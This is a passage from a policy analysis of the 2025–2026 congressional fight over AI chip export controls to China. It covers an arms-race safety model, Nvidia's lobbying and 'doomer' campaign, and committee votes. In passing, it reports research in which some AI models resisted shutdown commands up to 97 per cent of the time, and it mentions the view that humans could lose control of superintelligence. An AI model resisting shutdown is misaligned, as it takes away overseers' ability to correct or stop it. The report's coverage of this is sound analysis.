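| Only the rival cuts to 0.7 | 0.76 − 0.49*e* | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Both cut to 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.35*e* | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

When enmity is high, both teams cut safety precautions, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Neither gains ground on the other, and both can expect a worse outcome than if they had stayed careful.

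At *e* = 0.6, as at any enmity between about 0.43 and 0.78, the outcome depends on what each team believes. A team does best to stay careful if it thinks its rival is careful, and to cut safety if it thinks its rival has already done so. A false report that the rival is reckless can therefore make a careful team reckless, which gives the rival good reason to become reckless too. Ó hÉigeartaigh's self-fulfilling prophecy could work this way. However, this result depends on giving the teams only two levels of safety. When Armstrong and colleagues let teams adjust safety in tiny steps, they found a single balanced outcome for each level of enmity.

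Enmity also matters a great deal in their version. If two teams know nothing about either team's capability, and capability varies over the same range as safety, the chance of disaster is a half at full enmity, a third at *e* = 0.75 and zero at *e* = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology or merging projects. Export controls restrict technology sharing and probably make the other two harder.

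Another result is more favorable to the controls. At full enmity, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from a half to two-thirds, so a policy that leaves fewer developers could reduce the danger. Letting two teams see each other's capability has the same effect as adding a third, which counts against the hope that tracking chips will calm the race. But the model leaves out treaties, and negotiators would need that information to check that both sides were complying.

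### What a lead does in the model

The model also supports the hope that a large lead makes the leader more careful. Suppose one team already has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and cutting its safety from 0.9 to 0.7 would raise that chance only to 95 per cent. Even at full enmity, its expected payoff is 0.81 if it stays careful and 0.665 if it cuts safety, so it stays careful.

If the same cut raises the trailing team's chance of winning from 10 to 15 per cent, that team gains by cutting once *e* exceeds about 0.67, a lower threshold than in the even race. But it seldom wins, so the overall chance of disaster is 13 per cent, less than half the chance in an even race where both teams cut. This is good evidence that a lead can help, provided one careful team holds it, rather than several American companies racing one another.

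Armstrong and colleagues give a general rule for the case where all the teams know one another's capability. If the leader's advantage over the second team is Δ, the second team can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is the better choice only when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can keep a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

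The dispute about chip controls is therefore over whether they raise enmity more than they widen the lead. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, which allows a safety level of 0.8. If new controls widen the lead to 0.5 and raise enmity to 0.6, safety improves slightly, to 0.83. If they raise enmity to 0.8 instead, safety falls to about 0.63.

Estimates of *e* depend on what people expect from AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think the first country to build superintelligence could disarm all the others. For them, a rival's safe success is close to total defeat, so *e* is near 1. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI transforms work and the economy but gives nobody that kind of military power, so *e* is much smaller. A similar view of dominance appears in *Foreign Affairs*. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect humans to lose control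 of superintelligence whoever builds it. That puts *s* near zero for every team, so it hardly matters who wins and there is no reason to race. This may be another reason groups that want a ban seldom argue from competition with China.

In the model's terms, the safety groups' chip letters support a high *e*, because the groups warn of what China could do with AI that works. They leave out 1 − *s*, the risk that a system fails.

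Whether such letters do much harm depends on how much Beijing reacts to what Washington does. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, restraint would gain little, and the controls are worth having for the lead alone. If Beijing reacts, a new control is worth having only if it widens the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. Analysts can estimate the lead in months of compute, but nobody has a comparable measure of enmity.

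## The chipmakers' case against the controls and the groups

Supporters of chip controls think the controls widen the American lead, and many critics who fear a race agree on this point. Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and several free-market groups disagree. Like the hawks, they want the United States to win, but they think it wins by selling chips. Nvidia also claimed that people who fear AI and want to hold it back were behind the push for controls.

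### Winning by selling

The argument starts with foreign customers, whose choice of chips helps determine whose software and services they use later. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell for the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Sacks's test for any new control: "does this help the American tech stack dominate the world?" Sacks would count it as a defeat if, in five years, poorer countries ran DeepSeek's models on Huawei's machines.

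Foreign sales also pay for research. Americans for Prosperity's *GAIN or Lose act?* points out that the first chip of a new design costs billions of dollars and each later one far less, so a company that loses a large market has less to spend on the next design. The group cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York research that found American suppliers lost 2.5 per cent of their stock value on average when Washington restricted their Chinese customers.

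Finally, the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from their best competitor. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on developing better chips. Howell warns of "designing out", in which foreign firms replace all the American technology in a product. The United States then loses both the sale and its legal control over the product. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, therefore argued in 2025 that the best way to contain China was to keep it dependent on American chips.

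Only part of this argument is about China. An American company could lose all its customers in China and still keep those in other countries, such as Indonesia. Sacks's worry about poorer countries is a strong objection to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to limit chip sales to most of the world and Trump rescinded before it took effect. It is a much weaker objection to the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose ban covers only countries of concern.

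The revenue argument works only if chips are plentiful. If factories are running at full capacity, someone else would have bought any chip sold to China, and total revenue hardly changes. Gregory Allen, who also works at CSIS, told Transformer that there had been many more willing buyers than chips since 2022. Huang seemed to agree when he told investors that "everything is sold out", though Nvidia later distinguished between buying chips and renting them in the cloud. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July 2025 that he saw no shortage.

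CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that selling China the H200 does not reduce the supply of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, because the two use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory. That may be right, but American companies might want the H200s too. Nvidia would also have to lose an enormous amount in sales to China before it ran short of research money. In September 2026 it added $150 billion to its share buyback programme, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

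The argument that the controls give Huawei a protected market is harder to dismiss, although Beijing could tell Chinese companies to buy domestic chips whether or not Nvidia's were on sale. How much the controls have helped Huawei is an empirical question.

The underlying disagreement is about what the race is for. Woodhouse's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* quotes a 2025 interview in which Huang asked, "Does it really matter who gets there first?" He thought it didn't. His policy makes sense if AI is an ordinary technology that spreads over decades, because the prize is then market share. But selling chips to a rival is reckless if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage. Sacks's position is more awkward. Woodhouse notes that he puts China only three to six months behind and warns that regulation would throw away the US lead, yet he would sell Chinese companies all but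 the latest generation of chips.

### The satellite comparison

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in Townhall during the 2026 defense negotiations that Congress had made this mistake before. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, he voted for a defense bill that put commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for missiles and fighter jets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building supply chains without American parts and advertising "ITAR-free" satellites. The Defense and State departments eventually concluded that the restrictions were harming American industry and national security. The departments could not change the restrictions on their own because Congress had written them into law, and reform took nearly 15 years.

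The comparison is most useful as a warning that statutes are hard to undo. The House text of the MATCH Act partly reduces that difficulty because it expires after five years.

The comparison is looser in other ways. The satellite rules covered sales to allies too, so a French satellite operator had a reason to avoid American parts, but the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban gives a French data centre no such reason. The GAIN AI Act was a better match if the SIA was right that it would extend restrictions to more than 140 additional countries. The Chip Security Act is also a better match, because its location checks would apply to chips sold to friendly buyers. Industry executives say in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* that compulsory tracking would discourage any export deal.

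Satellite buyers could also turn to capable manufacturers in Europe, but buyers of leading AI chips have few choices outside the United States and its allies. The MATCH Act's sponsors hope to keep it that way. The comparison between satellites and chips will be stronger if Huawei catches up.

### The campaign against "doomers"

Nvidia questioned its opponents' motives from the start of 2025, but at first it did not accuse them of fearing AI. In a January statement, Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, described the Diffusion Rule as "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure". That spring Anthropic defended the rule, and Nvidia accused it of a hidden commercial motive, saying Anthropic was trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to Fortune.

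By the summer Nvidia was talking about doomers, a mocking term for people who think AI could destroy humanity. The New York Times (2025) reported on the campaign on 9 September, and a Korean newspaper article, 정's *미 의회 ‘첨단 AI칩 對중국 판매 제한’ 추진…엔비디아, 저지 로비전*, summarised its findings. In late July Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter had told Senate aides on a call that it was doomerism to fear that selling H20 chips to China would weaken America's economic and military leadership. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said effective altruists were using science-fiction stories about AI to push a failed policy. Nvidia stood to make up to $50 billion from selling AI chips to China over the following year.

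On 4 September, after the GAIN AI Act appeared in the Senate's defense bill, Nvidia said in a statement that the Diffusion Rule had been "based on doomer science fiction". It also complained of "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply", without naming any (Tom's Hardware, *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill*, 2025).

In November, Sacks attacked what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion network financed by billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors. Sacks mainly complained that these donors had turned Americans against AI, and he drew no particular connection to chips.

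Nvidia also spent more on conventional lobbying. Legis1 puts its spending in the third quarter of 2025 at $1.9 million, a sharp increase. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of corporate influence, gives $4.97 million for the whole year and $1.82 million for the SIA. These totals include lobbying on other subjects, such as energy. Even with that included, Nvidia's total is about 0.01 per cent of the $50 billion at stake. Supporters of the controls had corporate money too. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

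Huang's access probably mattered more than the lobbying budget. In December 2025 he met Trump and then held a closed meeting with Republican senators. One of them, Mike Rounds, told Fortune (2025) it was "a very healthy discussion". Huang's view of his opponents had not softened by July 2026, when he told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense".

### How Republican sponsors reacted

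The campaign baffled and annoyed the Republicans behind the GAIN AI Act, who did not consider themselves doomers. Senator Banks defended his proposal as an "America First" amendment. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*, he said Nvidia's resistance to such a common-sense measure made him "very suspicious", and that the company was spending "literally millions of dollars" to defeat it. Oren Cass of American Compass said putting American buyers first had nothing to do with doomerism, and that anyone who claimed otherwise had misunderstood the bill or was distorting it.

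A second wave of attacks, in January 2026, targeted Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act. ModelRepublic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* collected posts from about a dozen conservative influencers who turned on the bill within two days. Several used nearly the same phrases, and two made the same typing error, writing "Al" with a lowercase L instead of "AI". Some of the accounts had apparently taken part in earlier paid campaigns. This suggests shared talking points, but ModelRepublic found no proof that anyone paid for these posts, and Nvidia did not respond to its questions.

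Mast is a Republican, and so was every co-sponsor of the bill, but the influencers said Democrats, "Never-Trumpers" and former Biden staff were behind it. Sacks shared one of their posts and added the word "Correct". The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Mast accused the other side of paying its supporters.

### What the groups had disclosed

The claim that the safety groups hid their aims is mostly wrong. The Center for AI Safety warned of human extinction in 2023, and its Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 a year later. In October 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) used its social media feed to publicise a memo against selling Blackwell chips to China and, the next day, to share research in which some AI models resisted shutdown commands up to 97 per cent of the time. Brian McGrail of the Action Fund and Chris MacKenzie of ARI also argued for the GAIN AI Act in Transformer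 under their own names.

Nvidia has a better case about the chip letters, which did not mention loss of control. Someone who read only those letters could badly misjudge the groups. Gizmodo mistakenly described ARI as "a lobbying group for the AI industry" when it quoted Carson calling chips the "jet engine" of the American AI industry. Carson's language made the reporter's mistake easy to make.

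The groups disclosed less about their money. Some of their funding is public, but they named no donors when they endorsed the chip bills. Sacks was right that a few donors finance much of the field. But the $1 billion he cited was Weiss-Blatt's total for all efforts to study or reduce existential risk, so it is weak evidence of who paid for lobbying on chips. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wants the technology's benefits.

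The GAIN AI Act would also have been a strange way to slow AI down, since it would have sent more chips to American laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill because it would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. Chip controls in general do slow AI in China, but the groups openly said they wanted that.

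The hawks also came to their views on China without the safety groups' help. In 2021, before ARI existed, Senator Cotton, a co-sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, published *Beat China*, a report that called for cutting economic ties in strategic industries. Banks introduced a broad bill against the Chinese Communist Party in the House that year. Matt Pottinger and David Feith, who signed ARI's July 2025 letter against H20 sales, had both worked on China policy in Trump's first administration. The groups may have given such people technical help and useful arguments, but they did not have to trick them into opposing chip sales to China.

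Nvidia's public message also changed with the politics. Phenomenal World (2025) found that when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to the best American chips. Public arguments for selling to China grew louder as the White House became more receptive. This doesn't make those arguments wrong, but a company with $50 billion at stake was in a weak position to accuse others of hiding their motives.

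By November 2026 most of the suspicion had fallen on Nvidia. Lawmakers from both parties cited an alleged affair between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under federal investigation over whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. American intelligence reportedly suspects the former executive of working for Beijing. China's foreign ministry rejects the allegation, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law.

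### Whether the language of competition protected the groups

Talking tough on China did not keep the groups from being called doomers. Carson had talked about playing hardball with China since before Trump took office, and opponents still treated his cause as a doomer project. This was partly because both sides used the same language. Nvidia said it was defending American leadership, and eight of the accounts in ModelRepublic's collection attacked a chip control bill in the name of winning or dominating the AI race. Since both sides claimed to want to beat China, the claim didn't set the groups apart, and opponents looked for another reason to distrust them. They found one in the groups' published warnings about AI, which answer the charge of concealment but also made the doomer label easy to apply.

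The groups don't seem to have lost their Republican partners over the "doomer" label. Banks and Mast grew more hostile to Nvidia, and hawks were still signing letters with people from the safety groups in June 2026. The sponsors' reputations protected the bills more than the groups' choice of words did, because Republicans in Congress were unlikely to believe that Tom Cotton was a doomer.

It is less clear whether the "doomer" label influenced the White House and the House leadership. Sacks already supported selling chips to China, and the reasons he gave Senate Republicans in September 2025 were commercial. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that Sacks warned that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips and that the United States could lose the race to Huawei. By November, administration officials were calling House Majority Leader Steve Scalise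 and others to urge them to oppose the bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Congress left it out of the defense bill the following month, but Nvidia's access and its argument about market share could be enough to explain that.

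## What the alliance won on chips

The alliance lost its first major fight over chips in December 2025. A year later it was close to winning a bigger one, even though the same president was in office and Nvidia still opposed tighter controls. If this change came mainly from a scandal or an election, it is weak evidence that the safety groups' approach works.

### The defeat of 2025

Senators had added the GAIN AI Act to their defense bill by September 2025. The Senate passed the bill 77 to 20 in October, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025), but the vote covered the whole bill and shows little about what senators thought of chip sales.

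One attraction of the GAIN AI Act was that Republicans could support it without criticising Trump, who had just let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds. Few Republicans wanted to challenge him. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* reports that Democrats who wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about the H20 deal found no Republican support, and that a spokesperson for Senator Banks said he trusted the president's judgment. ARI's Chris MacKenzie told Axios that the bill would let Congress regain some control over exports "without going against the president's H20 policy".

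The White House opposed the bill anyway, and negotiators dropped it from the final text. Trump signed the defense law on 18 December, as Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA* records. That month he also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, with the government taking 25 per cent. The alliance therefore ended the year facing a looser chip policy than when Trump took office.

The H200 decision prompted the hawks' next bill. On 19 December, the day after Trump signed the defense law, Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act to give Congress a say over such sales. His draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, proposed a simpler ban that would have included the H200, but the committee had not taken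 up his proposal when it voted on Mast's bill in January.

### Three committee votes

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a committee willing to limit the president's future choices but divided over whether to criticise his last one. Republicans voted down a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endangered national security. Mast had revised the bill with technical help from the administration, even as David Sacks attacked it online. Mast replied publicly that he advised Trump against selling the H200.

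Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick cast the two votes against and did not explain them at the meeting. A third Republican, Darrell Issa, voted present. He said Congress was "not a good regulator" and wanted any congressional review to come early in the licensing process so it would not delay production.

The committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March by 42 votes to none. On 22 April it approved the MATCH Act by 36 to 8, according to the bill tracker The Lobby News. The MATCH Act was the most contested of the three, perhaps because it would cost American and allied companies the most. China supplied 19 per cent of the revenue of ASML, the Dutch toolmaker, in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Bills that only strengthened enforcement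 met no resistance. Also on 22 April, members voted 44 to 0 to allow ten years for bringing export-control cases, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

### A defense bill that would not move

On 14 July, news outlets reported that senators would add all three bills to their version of the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). They did so through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders agree on in advance. The same day, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defense bill. The motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Minority Leader Chuck Schumer objected to the bill's cost and to Trump's military action involving Iran. The package he was holding up included the MATCH Act, whose Senate version he had co-sponsored.

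The House passed its defense bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists none of the three chip bills among the main technology provisions. Their supporters would have to get them through House-Senate negotiations, where the GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier.

In September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, led other trade groups in asking congressional leaders to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. They argued that even the impression of growing government control over American technology did harm, and that the act would reinforce a belief abroad that American products could not be trusted. Anthropic was the notable exception among the large AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).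 Later that month Xi Jinping came to Washington, and Senate Democrats used his visit to demand votes on the chip bills. Schumer called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The defense bill did not advance until after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress.

### The Nvidia investigation

The Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads the case. It drew little public attention until November 2026, when Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admitted an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. He gave up his post and got it back 11 days later, with Trump's help. American intelligence reportedly believes that Alice Huang spied for China, which Beijing denies. *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with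 US policy* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about the spying claim.

On 1 December Huang spent nearly 12 hours answering House members' questions in private, and on 3 December he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. He conceded that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, though he had told Bloomberg a year earlier that the company had found no diversion. He insisted that Nvidia had never knowingly taken part and had found no proof against Megaspeed. He said the chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

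Huang's account raised doubts about Nvidia's own controls. Lawmakers said he had portrayed the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not. After Teter testified, Mast said the company probably still had the controls of a video game chipmaker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang also said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, and that Teter had then put it on a no-sale list. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* dates that decision to June 2025.

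Huang testified that computers containing Nvidia chips often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone set them up. This matters for the Chip Security Act because a chip in a box cannot respond to a location check. The Megaspeed case therefore supports physical inspections at least as much as it supports tracking software.

Huang said in his written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that America should always get the most advanced chips first. Banks asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act, which had rested on the same principle. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details and did not recall calling it detrimental to the United States.

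The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had approved the three bills for the final defense package shortly before he opened the hearing. When Eastland reported Scott's decision on 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, which still needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature. The odds are good because the defense bill has passed every year. But Trump had not endorsed the chip provisions, and negotiators often trade such provisions away. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. The article was published on the day Scott gave his approval. Steinhauser expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress gained more control over chips.

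### What the final text would change

The bills changed little in the last round of negotiation, but they were already weaker than some earlier versions. In January Meeks said the AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Blackwell sales to China for at least two years. The version headed for the defense bill sets a minimum of 18 months. If that period starts when the bill becomes law in December 2026, it could end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office.

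Congress may also get less power over individual sales than Mast wanted. The Senate text had dropped Congress's power to block licences, and Eastland reports no late change that restored it, though The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the act as letting Congress block them.

The Chip Security Act now calls for location tracking or a way of monitoring inventory, so exporters might be able to comply through inspections and paperwork, without location checks on the chips themselves. Nvidia's industry group called such checks "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the House bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him during technical talks that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*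 (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act's ban on servicing, and allied governments may have gained time to match American controls. The December analysis in Hindustan Times puts their deadline at eight months, up from 150 days in the House bill as introduced.

The alliance would still get most of what it had asked for. In the June 2026 letter they signed, Steinhauser and ARI's Eric Gastfriend asked for the three bills, limits on remote access, and sanctions for distillation. The AI OVERWATCH Act now includes a remote-access provision, which the White House added, according to The Korea Times. The measures Eastland describes leave out only the distillation sanctions, although Mast's committee approved a bill against AI model theft in April.

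The largest gain is that Congress would take some decisions away from Trump. He says he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would not change his stated policy, but while the ban lasted he could not offer those chips to Beijing in a trade deal. The ban would not cover the H200, the chip whose sale prompted Mast's bill.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

On 19 November Mast's committee released the government's licence records for AI chip sales to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Nvidia's H200 got most of the attention, but the records also covered a comparable chip from its American rival AMD. Nvidia and AMD could each sell 75,000 chips to the internet company Tencent or its subsidiary,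 and similar quantities to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The repeated figure suggests that BIS capped how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier.

The approved total is more than six times the Action Fund's estimate of the number of advanced chips smuggled in 2024. If the companies had delivered every approved chip, legal sales would have added far more to China's supply than the smuggling that the Chip Security Act is meant to stop.

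Few of the approved chips reached China. Many of the approved orders are listed as "not shipped". Reuters found in May that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any, and in July Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, though for a company of its size that could still mean thousands of chips. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

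Hawks still treated the approvals as evidence of poor judgment. Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the chips went to companies the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. The figure matches the approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, but the records do not show that these companies received the chips. His criticism of the licensing decisions holds either way, but any estimate of how much the H200 policy helped China should start from deliveries.

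Republicans on the same committee had used licence records this way before. In 2021 Michael McCaul, then its senior Republican, released documents showing 301 approved licences for almost $103 billion in sales to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BIS warned at the time that approvals alone gave little insight into actual exports, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*.

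### How much credit the groups can claim

The Nvidia scandal came too late to explain what is in the bills. Mast's committee had approved all three by April, and senators had agreed to put them in the defense bill by July, four months before Huang's relationship became news. The scandal probably helped the bills survive the final negotiation. The GAIN AI Act reached the same point in 2025, and the White House and Nvidia got it removed. In November 2026, after the news broke, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune both spoke favourably of new limits. Owen Tedford of the consultancy Beacon Research also saw a clear increase in momentum after the scandal, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*.

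But the scandal came soon after the Democrats' election victory, and their effects are hard to separate. Republican leaders knew that a Democratic Congress would take over in January and could write stricter bills, so they had a reason to settle the matter while they still controlled the text. The incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to fight for the provisions. Democrats also had a motive to back the bills without any encouragement from safety groups, since they wanted to attack Trump's deals with Beijing and his closeness to Huang.

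Hawks had wanted tighter controls for years. McCaul was pressing for stricter enforcement in 2021, before ARI existed. *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026), from his office, shows him still pressing five years later, with a bill to make BIS deny sensitive exports by default. Before the April committee meeting, FDD Action (2026) endorsed 15 export-control bills, including the MATCH Act. The hawks had the committee chairs, the bills and an outside lobby, so they could probably have brought similar legislation this far without the safety groups.

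The committee margins also limit what lobbying could have achieved there, since fourteen members would have had to switch sides to stop even the MATCH Act. If the groups made a difference, they more likely did it by shaping the bills, keeping them alive after the 2025 defeat, or persuading one of the few leaders who could have removed them. MacKenzie's comment about the GAIN AI Act shows that ARI was thinking about how Republicans could restrict exports without confronting Trump. The version bound for the defense bill takes that approach by banning only the chips that Trump already says China should not have. Hawks could easily have reached the same compromise on their own, particularly with the administration commenting on drafts.

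Public statements about who shaped the bills mostly credit people other than the safety groups. Mast credited the administration with technical help on the AI OVERWATCH Act. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Bill Huizenga thanked the administration and industry for their advice on his bill, and nobody quoted there mentioned a safety group. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation* says the select committee recommended the MATCH Act in its own report the week before the April vote. These statements are some evidence that safety groups had little influence on the bills, but politicians often credit officials and colleagues and leave out lobbyists.

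Drafting records would be better evidence. If a distinctive number or phrase from a safety group's proposal later appeared in a bill, and the sponsor's earlier draft lacked it, the group probably influenced the text. ARI has claimed this kind of influence over the 2025 defense law's provision for a committee on artificial general intelligence. A similar claim about the chip bills would be convincing if the sponsor's staff confirmed it.

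Witness lists could show which groups the committees invited to testify, but an invitation only proves access. It would be stronger evidence of influence if a member changed the bill after hearing a proposal from a group's witness. Lobbying disclosures are useful mainly for their dates. Organisations that lobby Congress above a modest level must file quarterly reports naming the bills they worked on and their total spending. If ARI had reported working on controls for chipmaking equipment well before the MATCH Act was introduced on 2 April 2026, it would have a better claim to have helped create the bill than if it first reported doing so that summer. But the reports do not show what lobbyists told any member or whether it changed anyone's mind.

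Public evidence suggests that the groups contributed little to the result. They gave hawks additional support, including from people outside the usual national security organisations, and they were still campaigning when the scandal created a chance to pass the bills. An account from the staff of Scott, Johnson or Thune could change that estimate, because any of the three politicians could have kept the bills out of the final package.

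## Whether chip hawks also backed oversight of American developers

Even if the safety groups did little to pass the chip bills, their alliance with the hawks could still help them by winning support for oversight of American developers. So far, the hawks have shown little sign of supporting it. Hawks in the Senate voted against preemption in July 2025, but so did almost every other senator. Other lawmakers introduced the main bills that would require American companies to test their models or report accidents.

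### The moratorium on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025 Congress thought about AI mainly as a contest with China. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares two Senate hearings. At the first, in May 2023, senators discussed licences and audits for AI developers. At the second, two years later, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, wanted to remove restraints on the industry, and he called the hearing "Winning the AI Race". Legislators, mostly in the states, introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, and many Republicans in Congress feared that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back.

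House Republicans responded by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so states that regulated AI would risk losing funds. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for laws that protect musicians from AI imitations. She then abandoned the compromise and moved to strip the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 to 1 on 1 July, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote to keep the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the vote as the first in a series of setbacks for the technology industry.

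Banks, Cotton and Ricketts voted with the majority, as did 49 other Republicans. Because nearly the whole party voted the same way, the result cannot show whether working with safety groups changed anyone's mind. The groups also had little time to win hawks over before the vote, since their push for the GAIN AI Act began only in September.

### One defense bill, two results

In a November post, Trump again told Congress to override state AI laws, through either the defense bill or a separate one, because otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). On 2 December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up on putting the measure in the defense bill, saying it "wasn't the best place" for it. Several Republicans had objected, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Governors Sarah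 Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida.

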